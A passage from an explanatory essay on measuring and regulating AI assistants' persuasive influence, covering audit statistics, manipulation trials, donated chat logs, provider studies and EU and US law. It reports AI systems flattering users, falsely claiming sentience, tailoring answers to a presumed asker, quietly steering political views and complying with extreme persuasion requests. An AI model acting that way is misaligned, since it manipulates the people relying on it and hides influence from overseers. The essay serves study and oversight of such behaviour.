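When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which answer that person wanted to hear. Part of the left-leaning slant that audits usually find may therefore come from models adjusting their answers to a presumed academic. The models' accounts may be wrong, but the swing in the table doesn't depend on them.

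Audits also go out of date. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one no longer moved towards liberal users on abortion but still moved towards conservative ones. Grok's average position barely changed between the releases, so an auditor who tracked only the average would have missed this difference.

### Behaviour that only some users see

In ordinary use, an assistant may have much more information about a user than the one political opinion it is given in an audit. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes how ChatGPT can add details about a user to its memory without being asked, when they seem useful for later conversations. An auditor's new account has no such memory, so the audit shows how the assistant responds to new users.

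Auditors can give their test accounts a history, but they have to guess which details matter. Ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the user is over 60, owns a home or was recently widowed, make 1,024 (2^10) profiles. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and political identity. At that rate, testing every profile on one question about pensions would take 51,200 conversations.

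A random sample of real conversations avoids the guessing, but it has to be large if the behaviour is rare. Suppose an assistant pushes a particular fund in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. The chance of seeing no example in *n* conversations is 0.999^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

So the auditor needs about 3,000 conversations. Suppose the assistant pushes the fund only to recently widowed users, who have 1% of the conversations, and does so in a tenth of their conversations. An auditor who knew to test widowed users would need only 29 conversations. By the same formula, an auditor who runs 50 conversations with one profile has a 95% chance of catching a behaviour only if it occurs in about 6% or more of conversations with that profile.

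A reviewer who sees an example also may not recognise it. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, a sample of 3,000 with 3 real cases will produce about 30 false alarms. The real cases may look harmless, because recommending a fund to a widow is normal. The pattern appears only when someone compares her answer with those other people received.

### Why answers don't reveal instructions or motives

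If an auditor finds that pattern, it could have several causes. A sponsor may have paid for it, the provider may have told the assistant to suggest low-risk products to vulnerable people, or the fund may have good reviews in the training data. Human raters may also have preferred answers that named a specific fund. Any of these could produce the same recommendations, so collecting more recommendations won't show which explanation is right.

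Timoneda makes this point about assistants' political answers, because companies disclose only part of what shapes those answers. Grok's conservative lean fits its makers' stated wish for an alternative to assistants they consider too progressive, but that doesn't show which step in Grok's development produced the lean or whether anyone intended that particular result.

Timing and comparisons between products can narrow down the cause of a slant. If the slant appears overnight without a new model, a changed instruction is a more likely cause than different training data. If it appears in the consumer app but not in the programmers' interface, something the company added to the app is probably responsible. Asking the assistant is much less useful. Grok, for example, has given contradictory accounts of its own instructions.

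Establishing a motive requires internal documents, such as the assistant's instructions, the guidance given to raters, contracts with sponsors and employees' messages about a change. Courts and some regulators can demand these, but an auditor who can only chat with the assistant can't. For some purposes the motive doesn't matter. If the fund is bad for widowed users, the provider should stop the assistant from recommending it to them.

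### Trials with people

Researchers need human participants to measure whether an AI's answers change people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a 0–100 scale. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side, or read information cards. For some participants, Gemini was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

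The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments measured what a conversation adds to one-sided information. On public policy, both versions of Gemini strengthened or reversed people's beliefs more often than the cards did. Instructing Gemini to use manipulative tactics raised the share of replies containing one from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not detectably increase persuasion. Counting tactics, as audits with simulated users do, is therefore an unreliable way to estimate persuasion.

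The results varied by subject and country. On investments, the manipulative instructions did strengthen beliefs more. On supplements, the version without those instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Results from India differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a trial in one country is weak evidence about an assistant that people use worldwide.

The results also depend on the choice of measure. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as reversed when it crossed the middle of the scale, so a move from 48 to 52 counted but a move from 5 to 45 did not. An average shift in points would capture the second change, but it can't distinguish a few complete reversals from many small changes. Ideally, researchers should report both measures. They should also measure beliefs and actions instead of trust, because trust can stay the same while an assistant's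 influence grows.

Researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm, so the funds and supplements were fictional and the sums of money small. For the same reason, no one could run a trial to see whether an assistant can talk cancer patients out of treatment. Trials in which the assistant is told to argue for one side also don't show what it does in ordinary use.

Ordinary effects are probably smaller, and detecting them takes many more people. To compare the average ratings of two equal groups, the usual formula is

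people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the standard deviation (SD) is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, detecting a shift of 2 points takes

2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450 people per group

| Shift to detect, in percentage points | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98 |
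| 5 | 392 |
| 2 | 2,450 |
| 1 | 9,800 |

Experiments in which an AI tries hard to persuade typically find shifts of about 10 points, which are large enough to detect with modest samples. A trial with 300 people per group can reliably detect a shift of about 6 points but could easily miss one of 2 or 3.

A trial needs fewer participants if it asks for people's opinions both before and after the conversation. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces the number of people needed by 64%, from 2,450 to about 880 per group, which outside researchers can afford. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could easily find even 4,900 participants, but it should ask them first, because people who agree to test a new version of an app haven't necessarily agreed to an experiment on their political opinions.

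### Donated conversations

Most trials last minutes, while a donated chat history can cover months. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people request their data from a company, and they can then pass it on to researchers. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) donated their ChatGPT histories this way. They needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, so the study provides little evidence about occasional users.

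Donated chat logs can reveal behaviour that a short experiment would not produce. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They found participants through public announcements, a support organisation and journalists. After reading samples of the logs, they defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to label every message. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer when either side expressed romantic interest.

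These figures don't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots flatter those users almost as much, the 80% figure does little to explain what went wrong. Nor can we tell from the logs whether romantic messages prolonged conversations or whether people who talked for longer became more romantic. Auditors can still use the logs to decide what to look for in larger samples.

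Larger collections have a selection problem too. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) completed an earlier study and donated their ChatGPT history. People are probably least willing to share embarrassing conversations, which may include those in which they depended most on the assistant.

A complete transcript may also lack the assistant's instructions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots, and the researchers kept 145 after removing unsuitable role-play and very short exchanges. The files did not record how users or companies had configured the characters. A reader could see a chatbot discouraging someone from leaving, for example, but could not tell whether it had been instructed to.

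### What a provider can see

Providers don't depend on volunteers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for signs that users might be losing autonomy in one of three ways:

- **Distorted beliefs:** for example, the assistant confirms that the government is following the user.
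- **Borrowed value judgments:** the user lets the assistant decide who is right or wrong.
- **Delegated actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations, using a system called Clio. One model discarded irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated each remaining chat from "none" to "severe" on each of the three problems and described what happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting users at length. The researchers worked from these summaries and from overall counts.

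Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The other two kinds each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

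These ratings describe a potential for harm. The researchers separately looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. One group of users had sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

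Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But mistakes by the rating model could push the rates up. Its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level is enough to rate a moderate case as severe. Since moderate cases are much more common, occasional errors of this kind could account for a large share of the cases rated severe.

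The study also fits the idea that trust amplifies influence outside the laboratory. The more users treated Claude as an authority, with remarks such as "you know better than me", the more often their conversations showed a potential for harm, and the more often that potential seemed to have led to actual harm. However, the same model rated both the deference and the harm from the same text, and people in a crisis may be more likely both to defer and to be harmed.

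In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three problems. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on advice and showed signs of regret. A provider that relied on ratings would therefore notice only harm that users recognised, and not all of it.

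Moderate and severe cases became more common in these rated conversations during 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, users had become more open, or different people had started leaving ratings.

A provider can also examine the training process, which an outsider who sees only a model's final answers can't do. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score possible answers during training. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite overreliance, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. The scores neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged answers that took decisions away from the user.

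Even so, the study did not measure persuasion, because the researchers didn't know what users had believed beforehand and examined each conversation separately, without following users over time. A mild slant that affected everyone could pass unnoticed, because no single conversation would look extreme. The provider would have to compare similar users who had received different answers, or run a randomised trial, to find it.

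### Privacy and access

Outsiders can't repeat the Claude study with another company's conversations, although Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that other providers could. Companies could give independent auditors the transcripts, but users have good reasons to object. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Almost half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and more than a third their finances.

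The same survey asked people to judge hypothetical cases of data sharing. They were more accepting when users had consented, or when the data was anonymous or had personal information removed. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, a university researcher or a technology company. Auditors therefore can't assume that people will welcome them just because their purpose is good. Consent is also incomplete in many conversations, as when someone agrees to share a request for advice about a quarrel with a sister who hasn't consented.

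Removing names doesn't fully protect users' privacy, because their chat histories can still reveal more than they chose to disclose. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which users openly described themselves, they asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It mistook half of the women for men, and inferring these traits isn't the same as identifying someone by name.

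Systems such as Clio release only summaries instead of transcripts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that Clio's safeguards do not guarantee privacy, and reports that Anthropic began a pilot in August 2026 that lets outside researchers run studies through Clio. Summaries also limit what an auditor can check. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some summaries did not match the conversations they described, and a researcher who can't read the originals can't correct them.

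Privacy protection can also remove the information an audit needs most. To find out whether widowed users get different pension advice, an auditor has to know which users are widowed, and a careful provider would delete that kind of detail before sharing the conversations. The provider could make the comparison itself and publish only the totals. That would expose fewer private details, but outsiders would have to trust the company about how it chose the conversations, what it counted as slanted, and whether it published everything it found.

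## Who has to answer for an assistant's influence today

A provider can study its assistant's influence far better than anyone outside the company. Whether anyone can require it to do so or to explain its findings depends on the company's own promises and on laws written mostly to address other harms.

To see what these rules cover, suppose a general assistant slightly favours charging drivers to enter the city centre. When adults ask about the plan in private chats, the assistant gives accurate facts, but it puts the case for the charge first and makes it a little fuller than the case against. No sponsor has paid for this, and the assistant doesn't use fear or flattery. On average, people end up 2 percentage points more in favour of the charge than they would after a balanced answer.

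### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI (2025) writes in its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, that an assistant "must never attempt to steer the user in pursuit of an agenda". Under the October 2025 version, steering can include selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints, so the road-charge answer could break the rule even if every sentence in it is true. When a topic has several sides, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each. OpenAI's example of a good answer on raising taxes for the wealthy describes the benefits and then the objections.

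European and American law set no comparable standard for what an assistant tells ordinary users about politics. OpenAI's own standard is open to dispute, and nobody outside the company is responsible for settling those disputes. OpenAI also wants each position to get attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. Many economists favour congestion charges, so OpenAI could defend the fuller case for the charge as a fair reflection of the evidence. A critic could reply that the charge is partly a question of fairness, on which economists have no special authority.

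The rule against steering also applies only when the agenda is the assistant's own. Developers are the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Their instructions rank below OpenAI's but above users', so they can override the default of objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in the policy, the correct response is a one-sided "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, though it forbids some forms of intentional deception by developers. In ChatGPT, customisation by outside parties must not introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. So a slanted answer about the road charge might break the rules in ChatGPT but be acceptable in a campaign group's app that runs on the same model.

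OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) highlights a narrower promise that, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI will never intentionally use system messages (its own hidden instructions to the model) to compromise objectivity. This would rule out a deliberate change like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa, but not a bias the model picked up accidentally in training.

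OpenAI also describes the Spec as a target that its current models don't fully meet. Training may lag behind a new rule, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or miss unusual situations. To track the gap, OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's rules as possible. Its newer models follow the rules more often, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The Spec describes the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory, so an assistant could pass the tests and still give slanted answers when it uses a person's saved details.

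Outsiders can use the Spec to criticise OpenAI, and OpenAI says it has changed the document in response to public feedback. The Spec is useful because without a published rule, nobody could tell whether a slant in the assistant's answers was accidental or deliberate. But it gives no independent body the right to inspect OpenAI's instructions or penalise a breach.

### How persuasion left one OpenAI framework and entered another

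OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a possible severe risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, a plan for managing dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical".

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities in April. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual changes in opinion fit the last condition poorly, because they take time and can be reversed. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators,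 or for its own usage rules.

The change removed a possible reason to stop a release. A model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. None of the measures OpenAI listed for persuasion includes a similar condition.

The subject has since returned because of European rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, covers "harmful manipulation" along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. The framework also has tables describing increasingly dangerous models for those three risks, but covers manipulation in a paragraph.

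OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing before it. This makes sense for influence operations, where the danger comes from a group of users who run many accounts or post the same propaganda, because testing a model can't show who will use it. But monitoring for suspicious users would not find the road-charge slant, because the users are behaving normally and the slant is in the model. A trial before release could find it. The flattering version of GPT-4o shows the need for such trials, since OpenAI released it without testing for sycophancy.

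The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the framework for European purposes. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also reviews important changes. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts. These directors can question managers, but they belong to the organisation they oversee, so they do not provide external accountability.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and Anthropic's rules

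In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation. This is the point at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes extra precautions.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company calls this threshold exploratory too. In April 2026 it added lower levels for significant but not severe harm from weapons, AI research and misaligned models, but not from manipulation. A 2-point shift on a road charge is far below the existing manipulation threshold.

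The framework also treats manipulation as *misuse*, in which somebody uses a model's dangerous abilities to cause harm. When a model leans one way by accident, nobody is misusing it. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft of a manipulative model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That defence is much weaker in private chats. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, few users noticed even open steering.

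Google DeepMind tests for manipulation with human participants. King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) explains that the company bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the methods from the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The company has published the materials so that others can repeat them. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the four main kinds of risk the framework covered.

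These tests measure something different from the road-charge lean. King distinguishes harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, from beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest. An answer that gives accurate facts but more of them on one side fits neither description, and a reviewer who counted appeals to fear or guilt would find nothing wrong with it. Such an answer could still be persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that an instruction to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other they tried.

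In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, outside researchers Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any tricks to get round its safeguards. Google DeepMind therefore had the most compliant model, even though it has the most explicit manipulation threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns how much harm a model could do, while the study tested whether it would agree to try. Still, the result shows that a company's having a framework is poor evidence of how its assistant behaves.

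Google DeepMind's checks are mostly internal. The company aims to give governments relevant information if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new section on governance "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on independent external testing. Outside testers can find faults a company missed, but they can't penalise it for them.

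Anthropic's public constitution for Claude, revised in January 2026, tells the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It also asks for balanced information on political questions by default. However, Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its 2024 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, because it judged that persuasion was not yet well enough understood.

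Anthropic and OpenAI have also published tests of political bias, which are closer to the road-charge case than tests of manipulation are. In November 2025, Anthropic described a method that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the answers. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage covers all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide to answers about politics. Both tests used a language model as the grader, which might not detect that one side's argument is slightly fuller than the other's.

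### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025. Article 5 is the closest thing in European law to a direct rule against harmful persuasion by an assistant, but an authority has to establish all of the following to use it:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
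- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

National authorities enforce the manipulation ban. The Commission's AI Office can also supervise an assistant when the same company built its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Fines have been possible since August 2, 2025, and can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly those on "high-risk" systems such as software for screening job applicants, but not the manipulation ban.

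The Act would almost certainly allow the road-charge answer. A slightly fuller argument for one side is hard to call a manipulative technique, and a reader can still make an informed decision after seeing it. Even if some people change their vote, supporting a road charge is not a significant harm. The Act also covers harm to groups, so a lawyer could argue that many small effects add up. But the lawyer would have to show that the answers changed decisions, which might take a study of thousands of people. They would then have to show that the resulting policy harmed somebody in a way the law should count.

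The Act's preamble explains that a provider need not have intended to cause significant harm, as long as the harm results from a manipulative practice. An assistant that frightened users out of taking necessary medicine could therefore break the ban by accident. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability or social or economic situation. An assistant that pushed a bad investment on recently widowed users would more plausibly break this rule than one that favoured a road charge, because the users could lose their savings.

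### The code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that assistants run on. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public safety or democratic processes. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed.

The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, which explains why it reappeared in OpenAI's documents. Under the code, companies should analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable, but OpenAI has published only what it describes as an exploratory approach to harmful manipulation.

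Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models and require changes. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So an independent body could now ask OpenAI why it hasn't developed tests for manipulation, and OpenAI would have to answer.

The Commission is less likely to use the code to ask about the road charge. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with examples such as influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns. A slight accidental lean is not strategic or coordinated. The Commission would have a stronger case for asking if someone at the company had introduced the lean to influence a national vote.

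### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The rule that comes closest to the road-charge case is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, though it doesn't mention manipulation. It puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT joined this group as a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under the strictest rules.

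The extra duties do not yet apply to OpenAI, which has until January 2027 to comply. It will then have to assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being, among other things. A slant that is trivial in each conversation can still matter if it reaches millions of voters. Looking at the service as a whole suits such slight influence better than Article 5 does, because nobody has to find a particular resident who suffered significant harm.

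To check what OpenAI reports, the DSA also requires an independent auditor to examine its compliance at least once a year and lets the Commission demand information and carry out inspections. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*, fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover.

It is unclear whether these duties cover ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. Many conversations involve no search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to deal with each function separately. Snapchat's designation is a precedent for a narrow reading, since it covers the social network but not private messages.

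Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest two ways the DSA could cover more of ChatGPT. First, OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its service, and the chat function may count as one. Second, even if it doesn't, the same model selects, ranks and describes search results, so an assessment of the search function has to consider how the model works. The second argument is safer, but it applies only when ChatGPT runs a search. If a resident asks about the road charge and ChatGPT looks up recent news, the DSA probably covers the answer. If ChatGPT instead answers from what it learned in training, the resident may not notice the difference, but coverage then depends on the first argument, which the Commission or a court would have to accept.

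Researchers who pass an official vetting process will also gain the right to request internal data to study systemic risks and whether OpenAI's precautions work. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results are drawing readers away from news sites. A researcher studying the road charge could ask for OpenAI's own comparisons of ChatGPT's answers on transport policy before and after a new model's release, and would learn much more from them than from another set of test questions. Researchers who have not been vetted have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which excludes private chats.

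OpenAI must also publish an archive of the advertisements it shows. The archive would help someone investigating a sponsored message, but it wouldn't include the road-charge answer, which isn't an advertisement.

None of this will happen quickly. The first large platforms came under the same duties in August 2023, and their first audit reports became public in late 2024. At that pace, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear in spring 2028. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X, in December 2025, two years after opening its investigation. Part of that fine was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, so the Commission does enforce that right.

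The duties also depend on how many European users an assistant has. If an assistant with 10 million had the same lean, these rules would not require its provider to assess that lean.

### American investigations and lawsuits

The United States has no general law on manipulation by AI. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026), an article by the American law firm Jones Walker, warns that chatbots may come under scrutiny if they mislead users or leave out important information about their limitations or incentives.

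To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a claim, an omission or a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The usual result is an order to change the practice. Companies generally face fines only if they have broken an earlier order or a specific rule.

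Commercial persuasion fits these tests much better than political persuasion. Jones Walker cites a disclosure by Macy's that shoppers who used its Gemini-powered chatbot spent 400% more than others. Most of that gap may come from shoppers who asked for help because they were already about to buy something. But if such a chatbot concealed why it recommended a product, the FTC could identify a customer, a purchase and a sum of money, whereas in the road charge example it could identify only a slight change in a resident's opinion.

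Section 5 can also give a company's promises some legal force. If OpenAI secretly told ChatGPT to favour the road charge, after publicly pledging not to use system messages in this way, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its users. The case would be weak if the lean were accidental, because OpenAI openly says that its models don't always follow the Spec. The effect is slightly perverse, because a company that makes no promises about neutrality can't be accused of breaking them.

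The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots concerns more obvious harms. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm and make money from users' engagement. This kind of inquiry carries no penalty for what the companies' answers reveal.

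The FTC can also provide external accountability by demanding the internal messages and instructions that would show why an assistant favors one side. But it must first decide that the matter is worth investigating, and a slight bias for or against a road charge gives it little reason to do so.

State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection laws, which mostly ban deceptive or unfair practices, and ask courts for orders and financial penalties.

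Jones Walker notes that courts have also begun to hold online platforms liable for harm to users' mental health, and cites recent findings against Meta and YouTube in California. A similar ruling against an AI provider would make it liable for harm to a user's health, but would not create a duty to give balanced answers about roads.

American governments would also have trouble imposing such a duty, because the First Amendment protects political speech, including one-sided speech by companies. Courts haven't settled whether it protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, as protected speech. The government has more freedom when it is the customer. A July 2025 executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that are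 truthful and ideologically neutral, but it doesn't cover a resident's private chat.

### State chatbot laws

Several states have passed laws specifically about chatbots. Washington's HB 2225, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on March 24, 2026, gives people a *private right of action*, meaning they can sue without waiting for a regulator. Jones Walker reports that the law sets transparency and safety requirements and targets "manipulative engagement techniques", such as a chatbot that imitates a romantic relationship with a minor. California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah have enacted similar measures.

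Washington's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives individual users a right to sue, but it covers chatbots that keep children emotionally attached, not ones that change an adult's view of a policy. It also works through the state's consumer protection law, under which someone who sues normally has to show an injury to their business or property, and a changed opinion doesn't count as one. The right to sue is useful only to someone who knows that something went wrong, and the resident has no reason to suspect that.

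California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, has similar limits. It requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is not human when a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation. A general assistant may count as a companion if it can meet someone's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Even then, its provider could follow every requirement without changing the answer about the road charge.

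A separate California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow those plans. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Political influence spread over millions of conversations is hard to fit into this definition, because it involves no single incident and its damage would be difficult to price.

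### Which rules reach the road charge

| Rule | Who can demand an explanation | What they must show | Possible sanction | Does it reach the slight lean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Nobody outside the company | A departure from the Spec | Bad publicity | Probably, but nobody can enforce it |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | National authorities, and in some cases the Commission | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | Up to 7% of turnover or €35 million | Almost certainly not |
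| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | A failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Unlikely |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission, and auditors | A failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk | Up to 6% of turnover | Possibly, from January 2027 |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | Deception or a substantial injury | Usually an order to change | Only if the provider misled users about it |
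| State consumer laws | Attorneys general | Usually a deceptive or unfair practice | Court orders and penalties | Only if the provider misled users about it |
| Washington's and California's chatbot laws | Injured users, through the courts | A missing disclosure or safeguard, and an injury | Damages | No |
| California's frontier AI law | The attorney general | A failure to publish or follow a plan for catastrophic risks | Up to $1 million per violation | No |

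Some changes to the case would give regulators more grounds to act. If a company that runs the toll cameras had secretly paid for the assistant's slant, regulators in Europe and the United States could treat it as hidden advertising. If the slanted advice were about pensions instead of roads, users could lose money, and both the FTC and a European authority could cite that injury. But if the user were 15 years old, almost nothing would change, because the rules for minors mostly concern emotional attachment, sexual content and self-harm.

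Most of these laws require a false claim or an identifiable victim, and slight political influence involves neither. In the invented election where an assistant changed 20,000 votes, no voter lost anything that a court would compensate. This gap in the law is partly deliberate. A newspaper can campaign for a road charge every day without breaking any of these laws, and few people would want a regulator to stop it. But unlike the assistant's influence, the newspaper's campaign is visible to its readers and opponents.

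Only the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a public authority a realistic way to ask about the lean without first finding a victim or a broken promise. From January 2027, the Commission could ask OpenAI whether it has measured how ChatGPT's answers affect political opinions before a vote. If OpenAI had only looked for influence operations, the Commission could object that its assessment was incomplete. It is less clear what the Commission could do if OpenAI had measured the 2-point shift, recorded it and decided it was too small to correct. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" precautions, but neither the Commission nor the courts have yet decided how much influence over voters an assistant may have before its provider must act.

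## Proposals for outside accountability and the objections to them

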